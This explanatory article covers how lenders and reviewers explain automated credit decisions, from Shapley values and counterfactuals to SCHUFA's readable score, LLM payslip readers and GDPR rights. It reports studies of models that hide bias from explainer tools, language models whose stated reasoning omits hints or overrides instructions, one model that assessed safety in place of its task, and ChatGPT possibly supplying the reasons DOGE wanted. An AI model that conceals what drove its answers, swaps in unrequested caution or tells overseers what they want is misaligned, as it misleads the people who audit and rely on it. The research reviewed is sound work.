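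The contribution of income depends on when the lender learns about it. If income comes first, it raises the score from 10% to 14%, or four points. If it comes after the missed payment, it raises the score from 13% to 23%, or ten points. Income's Shapley value is the average, seven points. The missed payment adds three points if it comes first and nine if it comes second, so its Shapley value is six points. The two values add up to 13 points, the gap between 10% and 23%.

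With $n$ features there are many more possible orders, and the formula averages over all of them:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected score when the lender knows only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. For the applicant's income, the formula gives ½ × (14 − 10) + ½ × (23 − 13) = 7.

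On their own, the two facts would raise the score by four and three points, which together would bring it to 17%. The remaining six points arise only because she has both a low recorded income and a missed payment, and the formula splits those points equally between the two facts by convention.

Twenty features form over a million possible groups, so SHAP usually works from a sample of them. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SHAP needs 500 extra model runs per explanation by default, and LIME needs 5,000. These runs cost little with a scoring model but a lot with a commercial language model. Using LIME to explain a language model's reading of one payslip would take 5,000 more readings, and the result would probably highlight the gross pay box, where the model did find the number.

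### What the chart shows about the refusal

The chart of Shapley values for this applicant correctly shows that her recorded income counted against her more than the missed payment did. A reviewer who checks the longest bar first would open the payslip and find within minutes that the income figure is wrong. But the chart itself could not show the error, because it would look exactly the same for someone who really earned 2,100 and had missed a payment.

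The mistake also distorts the rest of the chart. Suppose the lender would expect a score of 9% from an income of 4,200 alone. The same calculation then gives these contributions:

| Recorded income | From income | From missed payment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | +7 | +6 | 23% |
| 4,200 | −1 | +3 | 12% |

Correcting the misread payslip halves the missed payment's contribution, even though the missed payment itself hasn't changed, because in this model a missed payment counts more heavily against people with low incomes. A reviewer who left income aside and judged her on the missed payment would therefore be using a figure that the payslip error had doubled.

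Reviewers need to check short bars too. If a man earns 8,000 a month but his file lists 4,000, close to the average income, his income bar would be nearly zero, because a typical income hardly moves a score away from the average score. His real income might have lowered his risk by five points and got him the loan, but a reviewer who checked only the long bars would miss the error.

### Compared with whom

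Shapley values owe their reputation as the correct answer to a proof. As Chauhan and colleagues recount, they are the only additive feature contributions that meet three conditions: they add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. But the proof starts from $v(S)$, the expected score when some features are unknown, and somebody has to decide which people to average over to calculate it.

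The lender compared her with all its applicants, but it could have chosen a narrower group:

| Compared with | Average score | From income | From missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 10% | +7 | +6 |
| Applicants with the same recorded income | 14% | 0 | +9 |
| Applicants who also missed a payment | 13% | +10 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 23%, and each correctly answers a different question. The middle row explains why she scored worse than other people on 2,100 a month. Because everyone in that comparison has the same income, the row would lead a reviewer away from the income figure. A chart is therefore hard to use as evidence unless it states the comparison group.

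Software often fills in an unknown feature with values from other applicants. This can create records that no real person could have, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years at the same employer. The training data contained no such people, but the model's scores for them still affect the chart.

### When methods disagree

Different feature importance methods can give opposite explanations of the same prediction. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies four methods to a neural network's prediction of diabetes for one patient. SHAP showed the patient's body mass index as a reason against diabetes, while integrated gradients showed it as a reason for diabetes. Integrated gradients adds up how fast the output changes as each input moves from a starting value to the patient's own. Both methods showed that blood glucose mattered.

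Feature importance methods can give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022, after interviewing data scientists and comparing six methods on four datasets. They measured how many of the top features two explanations share, whether those features come in the same order, and whether they have the same sign. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. Many used the method they knew best.

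Even good agreement on these measures can hide large differences. If one chart gives income 51% of the weight and another gives it 99%, both have the same top feature with the same sign. The field also hasn't agreed on how to tell good explanations from bad ones. Rawal, Fu and colleagues cite a review of about 300 papers proposing new methods, a third of which offered only anecdotal evidence that their methods worked.

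Some feature importance methods disagree because they measure different things. *Rule of Thumb* introduces a method that treats a feature as important if knowing it helps someone predict the model's output. For a 30-year-old with a predicted diabetes risk of 23.5%, this method showed age lowering the risk, while SHAP showed age raising it. SHAP estimates how the output changes when the age in the record changes. The new method estimates how much learning that a patient is 30 should change a guess about the output, which may also reflect other differences between 30-year-olds and the rest of the patients.

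The difference matters in lending. Suppose a model ignores postcodes but relies on income, and incomes are low in one part of town. Changing an applicant's postcode would not change her score, but knowing the postcode would help predict it. A reviewer needs the first result to find out whether the model used the postcode, and the second to find out whether people from that part of town get lower scores.

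*Rule of Thumb* also compares explanations with passages that human annotators had marked as important in court cases. The new method scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74 and LIME 0.62, where random guessing would score about 0.5. These scores don't establish which method describes the model most accurately, because a model can base its answer on passages that no lawyer would choose. The 2025 paper, which has the same lead author, makes this objection to judging explanations by human annotations.

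The 2025 paper proposes a different test, and a reviewer could also do a rough version by hand. If income and the missed payment explain the refusal, the lender should have refused most other applicants with similar values for both. If it approved most of them, the explanation is incomplete. The applicant's explanation would still pass, because the reviewer would be comparing her with people who really earn 2,100.

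### Models built to mislead an explainer

LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial records, which often look different from real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a dishonest developer can exploit this difference. They built models that discriminated against real people by race or gender but switched to harmless features when a record looked artificial. On crime and credit data, both tools identified the sensitive feature when the model was openly biased. When the bias was disguised, the tools shifted importance to unrelated features.

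Chauhan and colleagues repeated the experiment on the COMPAS data and got nearly identical results. The deception depends on how well the model recognises artificial records, which they measured with the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. SHAP failed gradually from around 0.5, while LIME failed quickly from about 0.75. Their defence multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value, and it stayed reliable up to about 0.75 before declining slowly. However, they tested it only against models designed to fool LIME or SHAP separately, so a developer who knew about the combination might well defeat it.

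Using only real records seems safer. *Rule of Thumb* uses the system's past inputs and outputs, so there are no artificial records for the system to recognise. The deployer could still mislead an auditor by choosing which past records to hand over.

A reviewer who suspects discrimination should compare outcomes across groups directly. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, tried to make a model that predicts alleged human-rights violations less prone to stereotypes by changing how they trained it. Its accuracy and the gaps between groups stayed the same, but its SHAP explanations got worse, because the prediction was harder to reproduce from only the words they ranked highest. This happened in all five training runs, so a change in a model's explanations is poor evidence of a change in its fairness.

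### What Shapley values can't settle

Even when the model hasn't been rigged and everyone agrees on the comparison group, a bar of "+7" for income doesn't imply that a slightly higher income would have lowered the score, though it's natural to read it that way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that this inference is invalid in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024).

The proof covers methods, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, that have two properties. The contributions they assign to features add up to the gap between the model's score and a baseline, and their explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of the two separate explanations. A reviewer might use these contributions alone to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a small raise would lower the applicant's score. If the model can be as flexible as a neural network, no way of doing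 this is guaranteed to be better than guessing.

A model with income as its only input shows why. Income's Shapley value is then the applicant's score minus the average score. Risk may fall steadily as income rises in one such model and rise a little just above 2,100 before falling in another. Both models can give her the same score and have the same average, so they can produce the same bar, which doesn't show how either would score her at an income of 2,200.

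This is a worst-case result. Many lenders don't let a model's risk estimate rise with income, and that restriction rules out the second model. The paper also recommends deciding on the question first and then running the model on it, which is easy to do in a loan case. A reviewer who enters 4,200 and gets 12% learns more than she could from a chart.

### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who all later worked on *Rule of Thumb*, proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain a decision without revealing how the model works. The software searches for the record $x'$ that is closest to the applicant's and leads to approval:

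$$\min_{x'} D(\tilde{x}, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{d}(x') = 1.$$

A counterfactual concerns only the lender's limit, which determines whether a loan is approved. It might show that the applicant would have got the loan with a monthly income of 2,700, which would bring her score just under 20%. Shapley values divide up the 13-point difference between her score and the average, and take no account of the limit.

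It would also be much more useful to her. She earns 4,200, so if the letter said "You would have been approved with an income of 2,700", she could work out that the lender had the wrong figure, even without seeing the 2,100. The advice to "increase your income and apply again" contains no number, so it wouldn't help her find the error.

There is usually more than one counterfactual. With the same recorded income and no missed payment, the applicant might have scored 13%, which is also an approval. If the lender told her only that, she would probably conclude that the missed payment was why she was refused the loan. The counterfactual the software finds depends on $D$, the measure of distance, and somebody has to decide whether one missed payment is a bigger change than 600 in income. A lender can reduce this problem by giving several counterfactuals that change different inputs, each showing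 the value on file next to the value needed.

A counterfactual can also describe an impossible person, such as someone whose income has risen while her debt and debt-to-income ratio have stayed the same.

### How a chart becomes a refusal letter

American lenders have to give the main reasons for refusing credit, and many derive them from feature importance methods. The lender calculates how much each feature contributed, combines related ones such as salary and bonuses, and drops those that helped the applicant. It ranks the rest, keeps the top few, usually no more than four, and replaces each with a standard phrase. The applicant's letter might list reasons such as "income insufficient for the amount requested" and "past payment problems".

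The ranking depends on the comparison group here too. Under the official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that uses a scoring system can compare an applicant with all applicants or with only those who scored at or just above the pass mark. If most people who barely pass have low incomes and clean payment records, comparing her with them would move the missed payment to the top of the ranking.

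The choice of method can matter as much. In the diabetes prediction, SHAP counted BMI in the patient's favour, but integrated gradients did not. If the prediction had been a loan refusal, the lender could have listed BMI as a reason using integrated gradients but not using SHAP.

The letter omits the most useful information, the income of 2,100 used in the calculation, and describes the applicant's income only as "insufficient". She might think her actual income of 4,200 was too low for the loan she wanted. The letter would accurately describe how the model reached its score, and she would have no reason to question it.

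### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read. An after-the-fact explanation has to be wrong about the model in some cases, because if it always matched, the organisation could use the explanation as the model. Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. On data with meaningful columns, such as income and payment history, the difference is often small. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age and criminal record that predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Many models can be equally accurate on the same data, which supports her argument because some of them may well be simple.

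A points table is the most familiar readable model in lending. Each feature is assigned a number of points, and the score is their sum. The order in which the lender learns the facts doesn't matter, because a missed payment lowers the score by the same number of points at any income. Explaining the score doesn't require the artificial records or the sample of possible orders described above, and the applicant can check the addition herself.

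Even with a readable points model, someone must choose what to compare an applicant with. An applicant who gets 60 of 90 points for income is 30 below the maximum, but may still be ten above the average. Adding up points will also misjudge some people if low income and missed payments together carry more risk than the sum of their separate risks. Rudin's argument is a good reason for a lender to try a readable model first, but only a test on the lender's own data can show how many good borrowers the model would turn away.

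For the refused applicant, a points table would help most if it showed the recorded income of 2,100 next to the points.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

The German credit bureau SCHUFA, which holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, is trying out a readable score. According to Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, it launched the new score on 17 March 2026, replacing about 250 pieces of data with twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. The score runs from 100 to 999, consumers can add up the points for each criterion themselves, and they see the same score as companies.

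The biggest single item is a record free of payment defaults, which Expatica, a website for people living abroad, puts at 264 points. Time at the current address is worth up to 94. SCHUFA's own pages give the rules for four of the others:

| Criterion | Maximum | Full points for | No points for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries and transactions for current accounts and credit cards in the past year | 117 | None | Three or more |
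| Inquiries from outside banking in the past year | 99 | None or one | Four or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 15 years or more | Under six months |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 20 years or more | Under three months |

Outsiders can check some of SCHUFA's claims about its new score by adding up the points, which nobody could do with the old one. SCHUFA states that it has cut the weight of inquiries from 40% in its old score for banks to about 20%. Profee's *SCHUFA 2026 update* lists the maximum points for all twelve criteria, which add up to 999. The two criteria for inquiries, one for accounts and cards and one for other inquiries, make up 216 of those points, or 22%.

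SCHUFA also reports that the new score predicts well and that tests by its business customers confirm this. If so, this supports Rudin's view, although the evidence comes from the company that sells the score. According to SCHUFA figures given by Huertas, 83% of consumers stayed in the same score class after the change, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. If these percentages apply to everyone on file, more than five million people were downgraded.

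vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) collects complaints that reached Germany's consumer advice centres between March and May. They show what people still object to when they can see the points, but not how common the problems are, because the federation chose especially striking cases.

Many people object to the criteria themselves. One man had more than 300,000 euros available and no debts, and scored 695. That can happen because neither savings nor income is among the twelve criteria listed in IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?* A 22-year-old complained of losing points for being young. Nobody that age could realistically get full marks under SCHUFA's rules for credit cards or bank contracts. Another person asked what their flat had to do with their finances. Readable rules made these objections possible but don't resolve them. A reviewer would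 need evidence that people who have moved recently default more often, and somebody would have to decide whether that is a fair reason to charge them more or turn them away.

Other people asked why their score had dropped and received general information about the method instead of an explanation of their own case. Someone whose rating fell in the changeover wants to know what changed, but the points explain a score at only one moment, and the old and new scores aren't comparable.

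In the complaint most like the loan applicant's, a consumer wanted SCHUFA to correct a wrong entry for how long they had lived at their address. The bureau offered to do so only if they supplied an official certificate, which costs money, and didn't tell them where it had got its information. Another consumer asked for a review and was told only that the score was correct, which may have been true in the sense that the points were added correctly.

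In September, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA's readable score isn't its only one. Banks can also buy a separate mortgage score with different criteria and weights, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), and business customers can get additional data from a pool of up to 40 items. Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) adds that banks request the mortgage score about 300 times a week, which is very few for a bureau of this size. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score.

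IT Finanzmagazin accepts that a bank needs to assess a 500,000-euro mortgage differently from a 5,000-euro loan, but objects to the secrecy. Since 20 November, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf, 2026, *Schufa*). But its older industry-specific scores will stay in use until the end of 2028, and only about a quarter of the companies that used them had switched by March. Someone refused credit in Germany today can check all twelve criteria in their SCHUFA account and find every point correct, even if the lender used a different score.

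## What prompts and stated reasoning show

A points table or a feature-importance chart can show how a recorded income of 2,100 led to a score of 23%, but it doesn't cover the earlier step, in which a language model read the applicant's payslip and entered that figure. For that step, the lender's team can offer the instructions it gave the model and whatever the model wrote about how it reached its answer.

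### What determines a language model's output

In a business process, a language model receives text from several sources, and its answer also depends on things other than text.

| What shapes the output | In the loan |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The lender's standing instructions to the payslip reader |
| Template | The fixed wording into which software inserts each applicant's details |
| The person's documents | Her payslip |
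| Retrieved text | Passages that software looks up, such as the lender's policy on overtime |
| Tool results | The output of a calculator or a search of a company register |
| Model version | The exact release that ran that day |
| Sampling settings | How software picks each word from the likely candidates |

When a team hands over "the prompt", it usually means the first two rows of the table. Those rows are the same for all 10,000 applicants, so they can't explain why the model entered 2,100 for one person and 3,650 for the next. To reproduce an answer, a reviewer needs everything in the table, and some of it may no longer exist. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of its results because Google had retired the model and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A reviewer who reran an old Gemini 3.5 Flash case under those conditions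 would be testing a different model from the one that made the decision.

The most important sampling setting is the *temperature*. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that software at temperature zero should always pick the most likely next token, while at higher temperatures it picks at random, with likelier tokens having a higher chance. The payslip reader gave "2,100" a probability of about 95%, so at a temperature of one, about one run in 20 would have produced a different answer from the same prompt and payslip.

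Even at temperature zero, identical requests can get different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right would give 1,000, but adding the two fours first would give 1,010. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, of how this affects language models. A provider processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the sums. The answer to a lender's request can therefore depend on how many other customers were using the service. Fixing the *seed*, the number that determines the random draws, doesn't prevent this.

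Engineers can get identical outputs with special software, though with some drawbacks, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). But a lender that rents a model often can't control the hardware it runs on, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

These numerical differences are unlikely to matter in the refused applicant's case. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that they barely change token probabilities near zero or one, but significantly change those between 0.2 and 0.8. The three tokens in "2,100" all had probabilities close to one, so reruns at temperature zero would almost certainly repeat the mistake. If a model gave "approve" and "refuse" roughly equal probabilities, its answer could easily switch between reruns.

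### What a prompt proves

A prompt is good evidence of what the deployer asked for, as a 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York shows. In spring 2025, two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending, chose grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of projects and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He wanted a yes or no and a brief explanation. Court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, show that he did this for 1,162 grants.

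The words "at all" meant that even a slight connection to DEI was enough. Fox didn't define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He supplied only the short descriptions, so ChatGPT had no grant applications or expert reviews to consider. A reviewer can establish all of this without knowing how ChatGPT works.

The judge found the terminations unlawful in May 2026 (ABC News, *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'*, 2026). The government couldn't shift responsibility for the classifications to the software, because the District Court treated ChatGPT as the government's "chosen instrument".

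The prompt doesn't prove that ChatGPT applied the criterion sensibly. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and its explanation described the industry's lobbying and ended in "#DEI". The court suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is plausible, but the prompt and the answers can't show whether it happened. Someone could test it by sending the same descriptions with a more neutral question and counting how many answers changed.

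The lender's prompt contains the instruction "Enter the applicant's monthly income," which shows that the lender asked for the right figure. The instruction also helps the applicant, because together with the payslip and the entry of 2,100, it shows that the model didn't do what the lender wanted. If the prompt has no rule for payslips that cover part of a month, the lender left out a rule it needed. An instruction to mark down people with foreign names would be evidence of a discriminatory policy even if the model ignored it.

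A model can also depart from its instructions without showing this in its reasoning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined the reasoning that models wrote when they were unfaithful to their task. GPT-4o typically discussed the structure of the documents and never mentioned that it was overriding its instructions. Claude Sonnet often assessed safety instead of doing the task. Its reasoning looked responsible, and only a reader who had the original instruction could have noticed the substitution. A reviewer should therefore ask for the prompt as well as the reasoning.

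### How much outputs change

Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, measured how consistently models answer easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Their test has 136 families of four similar questions, which differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. They put each question to 18 models six times. If a model answers a question correctly in $c$ of the six runs, the chance that four of those runs picked at random are all correct is

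$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

Multiplying this figure across the four questions gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. Suppose a model gets three questions right in all six runs and the fourth in five of six. It is right in 23 of 24 runs, or 96%, but its chance of getting all 16 right is 5/15, or 33%.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but their average score for getting all 16 right was 85.8%. These results probably overstate the problem for ordinary work, because the test kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. People got 91% of the basic versions right. But 73% of the models' wrong answers were in visual perception, which includes reading text in images, so a lender that accepts photographs of payslips should take these errors seriously.

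It is less clear how much a prompt's wording matters. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and concluded that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A rigid scoring rule would count "4,200 a month" as wrong if the stored answer were "4200", so a prompt that changed only the format of the answer would seem to make the model less accurate.

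But scoring can't explain every difference. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked 20 genes from identical data using two similarly worded prompts. The two lists were nearly the same for some models but had little in common for others, even when each prompt gave very stable results in repeated runs. A team that gets the same answer every time it reruns a prompt still doesn't know whether a slightly different wording would have changed it.

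The order of information can also matter. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) lists the order of examples in a prompt among the known influences on a model's output. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) moved a chosen wrong answer to the top of a multiple-choice list, and models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs, about 3%. Some of those switches may have been due to chance. For a lender that handles thousands of files, even a small effect is a reason to keep documents in a fixed order.

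### Why stated reasoning is weak evidence of cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and most will explain an answer on request. The model generates this *stated reasoning* in the same way as the answer, so the reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer or include something that didn't. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the answer.

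Researchers usually can't observe the true cause of an answer, so they introduce one themselves. In Young's experiment, a model first answers a multiple-choice question without help. It then gets the same question with a hint towards a particular wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks it is correct. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

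Anthropic researchers used this design in 2025. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Young's own study covers 12 models with downloadable weights, most of them newer, and 10,276 switched answers. The models acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases, ranging from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little effect on the rate.

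This doesn't necessarily mean that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate rose from 39% in the first study to 75% in the second, but Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. Classifying the same answers a second way gave an overall rate of 83% instead of 70%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but every model sometimes failed to mention the hint.

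How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged one that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key 79% of the time, but one about their own supposed earlier answer only 36% of the time. When a reviewer asks a model to reconsider a case in the same conversation, its earlier answer is part of the prompt, so the model may repeat that answer because it is there and give a different reason for it. The reviewer can avoid this by starting a new conversation.

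Final answers can reveal much less than the reasoning behind them. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, finds that in 55% of cases either the reasoning or the answer mentioned the hint, but not both. A case note copied from the final answer could easily omit the influence that mattered most. Asking for the full reasoning may not help, because many commercial models show customers only a summary.

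In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found similar omissions without planting hints about the right answer. They gave seven models pairs of applications that differed in one characteristic. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the loan applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12% of the cases where the decision changed.

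The researchers ran each version only once, so any single changed decision could be random. But the changes went mostly in one direction, with a net difference of about 92 approvals. If religion made no difference, about as many decisions should have changed in favour of minority religions as against them. The result shows a tendency in the model, but it doesn't prove that religion decided any one application.

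Changing only one characteristic is also difficult. A new first name can suggest a different age or social class as well as a different sex. A quality check removed 42% of the characteristics the researchers had planned to test because the edited applications differed in other ways too. The researchers acknowledge that some flawed comparisons may remain.

### What stated reasoning is still good for

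Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that an explanation is useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make predictions about people, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. (One of the seven datasets used moral dilemmas instead.) Five other models then had to guess what the first model would answer when one or two details changed, both with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of wrong guesses that the explanation removed:

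$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors. The actual reductions ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models behaved.

Much of that benefit remained when the researchers substituted an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. The substitute removed about nine tenths as many errors as the model's own explanation. A model's account of itself seems to contain some special knowledge, but most of its value here came from being a sensible explanation of the answer. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five guessers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men, explaining that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers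 swapped the sexes, it steered the car into the men.

In practice, the readers of these explanations are usually employees and applicants. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test with human users as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

Stated reasoning is most useful to a reviewer when it contains facts she can check. Suppose the payslip reader wrote, "Gross pay is 2,100, so monthly income is 2,100." The reviewer can look at the payslip and see that it covers only 1 to 15 June. She doesn't need to know whether the sentence describes what happened inside the model, because the income figure is wrong either way.

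The grant case shows this too. Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations on DOGE's list, but he could see that some of them identified no connection to DEI. He asked DOGE to spare those grants, and DOGE refused. When lawyers later showed him the explanation for a project to digitise books with movable flaps, he agreed that it "mischaracterizes the grant".

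A false statement in the reasoning is therefore a good reason to reopen a case, but reasoning with no visible mistakes doesn't show that the decision was sound. The payslip reader could have written only "The document shows income of 2,100", and the reviewer would have had nothing to object to until she opened the payslip.

### Tests a reviewer can run

A reviewer can learn more about what influenced an output by changing the inputs and rerunning the model. The lender's team would normally run these tests for her, starting from the original prompt, documents, model version and settings, if it kept them.

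Running the same case repeatedly shows whether the answer was a fluke. If a lender used a language model to recommend approval or refusal, and 12 of 20 runs recommended refusal, the applicant's result depended partly on chance. If all 20 runs recommended refusal, the answer would be fairly stable, although up to about 14% of further runs could plausibly differ. A stable answer can still be wrong. The payslip reader, for example, would enter the wrong income about 19 times in 20. The team should also try several rewordings of the prompt.

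Auditors can test whether a fact affects a model's answer by changing only that fact in the prompt. They have to run both the original and the altered prompt many times, because a model that approves an application half the time will give different answers in half of all pairs of runs, even if the prompt stays the same. Suppose the model approves the application in 6 of 20 runs with the original prompt and 15 of 20 with the altered one. If the fact had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur in only about 1 of 100 such tests.

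For the payslip reader, 20 runs of each version could look like this:

| Version | 2,100 | 4,200 | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payslip, dated 1–15 June | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Dates changed to 1–30 June | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Original dates, with "half-month pay" printed beside the figure | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Original payslip, with a rule for part-month pay added to the prompt | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Changing the dates made no difference, which suggests that the reader was ignoring them. If its reasoning had included "I checked the pay period", the reviewer would have good reason to doubt that claim. The model could convert half a month's pay when the payslip labelled it clearly, so the lender should recheck other applicants whose half-month payslips had no such label. Because adding a rule to the prompt fixed the problem, the applicant could fairly complain about how the lender had set up the reader. She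 wouldn't need any of these results to get her income corrected, because the payslip already proves the mistake.

Removing a document tests whether the answer depended on it. If the answer changes consistently, the document mattered, although the model may have reacted to the gap in the file instead of the missing information. Replacing the document with an irrelevant page of similar length helps distinguish these two causes. If the answer doesn't change, another document may contain the same information. For example, if the applicant had sent payslips for both halves of June, each showing 2,100, removing either one might change nothing, so the team would also have to remove both.

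Suppose she had also sent a letter from her employer giving her salary as 50,400 a year, or 4,200 a month. If the reader entered 2,100 just as often with the letter as without it, the lender could truthfully tell her that it had received the letter, but would have no basis for claiming that the reader had taken it into account.

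## What the law entitles a reviewer to know

A reviewer needs the lender's help to run such tests, because the payslip, prompt and recorded income are all in the lender's systems. How much the lender must hand over depends on where the applicant lives and who is asking. A reviewer inside the company can usually open the whole file, and regulators and courts can demand documents under their own powers. Most laws on automated decisions give rights to the affected person instead. Those rights matter to every reviewer, because the applicant knows she doesn't earn 2,100 a month but can't object to that figure until she sees it.

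### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision about a person, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The invented lender's refusal fits this example because software read the payslip, calculated the score and applied the limit before any employee looked at the file.

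A company may make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. European data protection authorities read the article as a ban, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

Article 15(1)(h) entitles someone subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Another part of Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them, however it makes its decisions. That copy should include the income of 2,100, so it is probably the fastest way for the refused applicant to find the error. The lender normally has a month to supply it. But she would have to think of asking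 for her data, when she wants to know why the lender refused her.

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so if an employee had properly weighed her case before refusing it, the lender would no longer owe her an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). A nominal check wouldn't remove that duty, because the authorities' 2017 guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful. The gap matters less for consumer loans in countries that have adopted the 2023 credit directive, which gives borrowers a right to an explanation even when the decision isn't fully automated.

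### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on what a company has to explain began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The court papers call the customer CK.

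*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that the credit score CK could see was good, yet the operator had received and acted on a negative assessment. She couldn't tell whether Dun & Bradstreet had used wrong data, calculated a second result, or applied a stricter rule than she assumed.

She complained to the Austrian data protection authority. An Austrian court eventually found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by giving her neither meaningful information about the logic involved nor a sufficient reason why it couldn't. Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* recounts that when she tried to enforce that decision, the authorities refused because they thought the company had already done enough. The Administrative Court of Vienna then asked the Court of Justice what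 the company had to do.

According to cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the Vienna court thought a sufficient answer would give CK the data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. A lender might, for instance, treat every income between 2,000 and 2,499 alike. The court also wanted her to get a list of other people's scores under the same rule, from six months before hers to six months after. CK could have used the list to check whether the company treated similar people alike.

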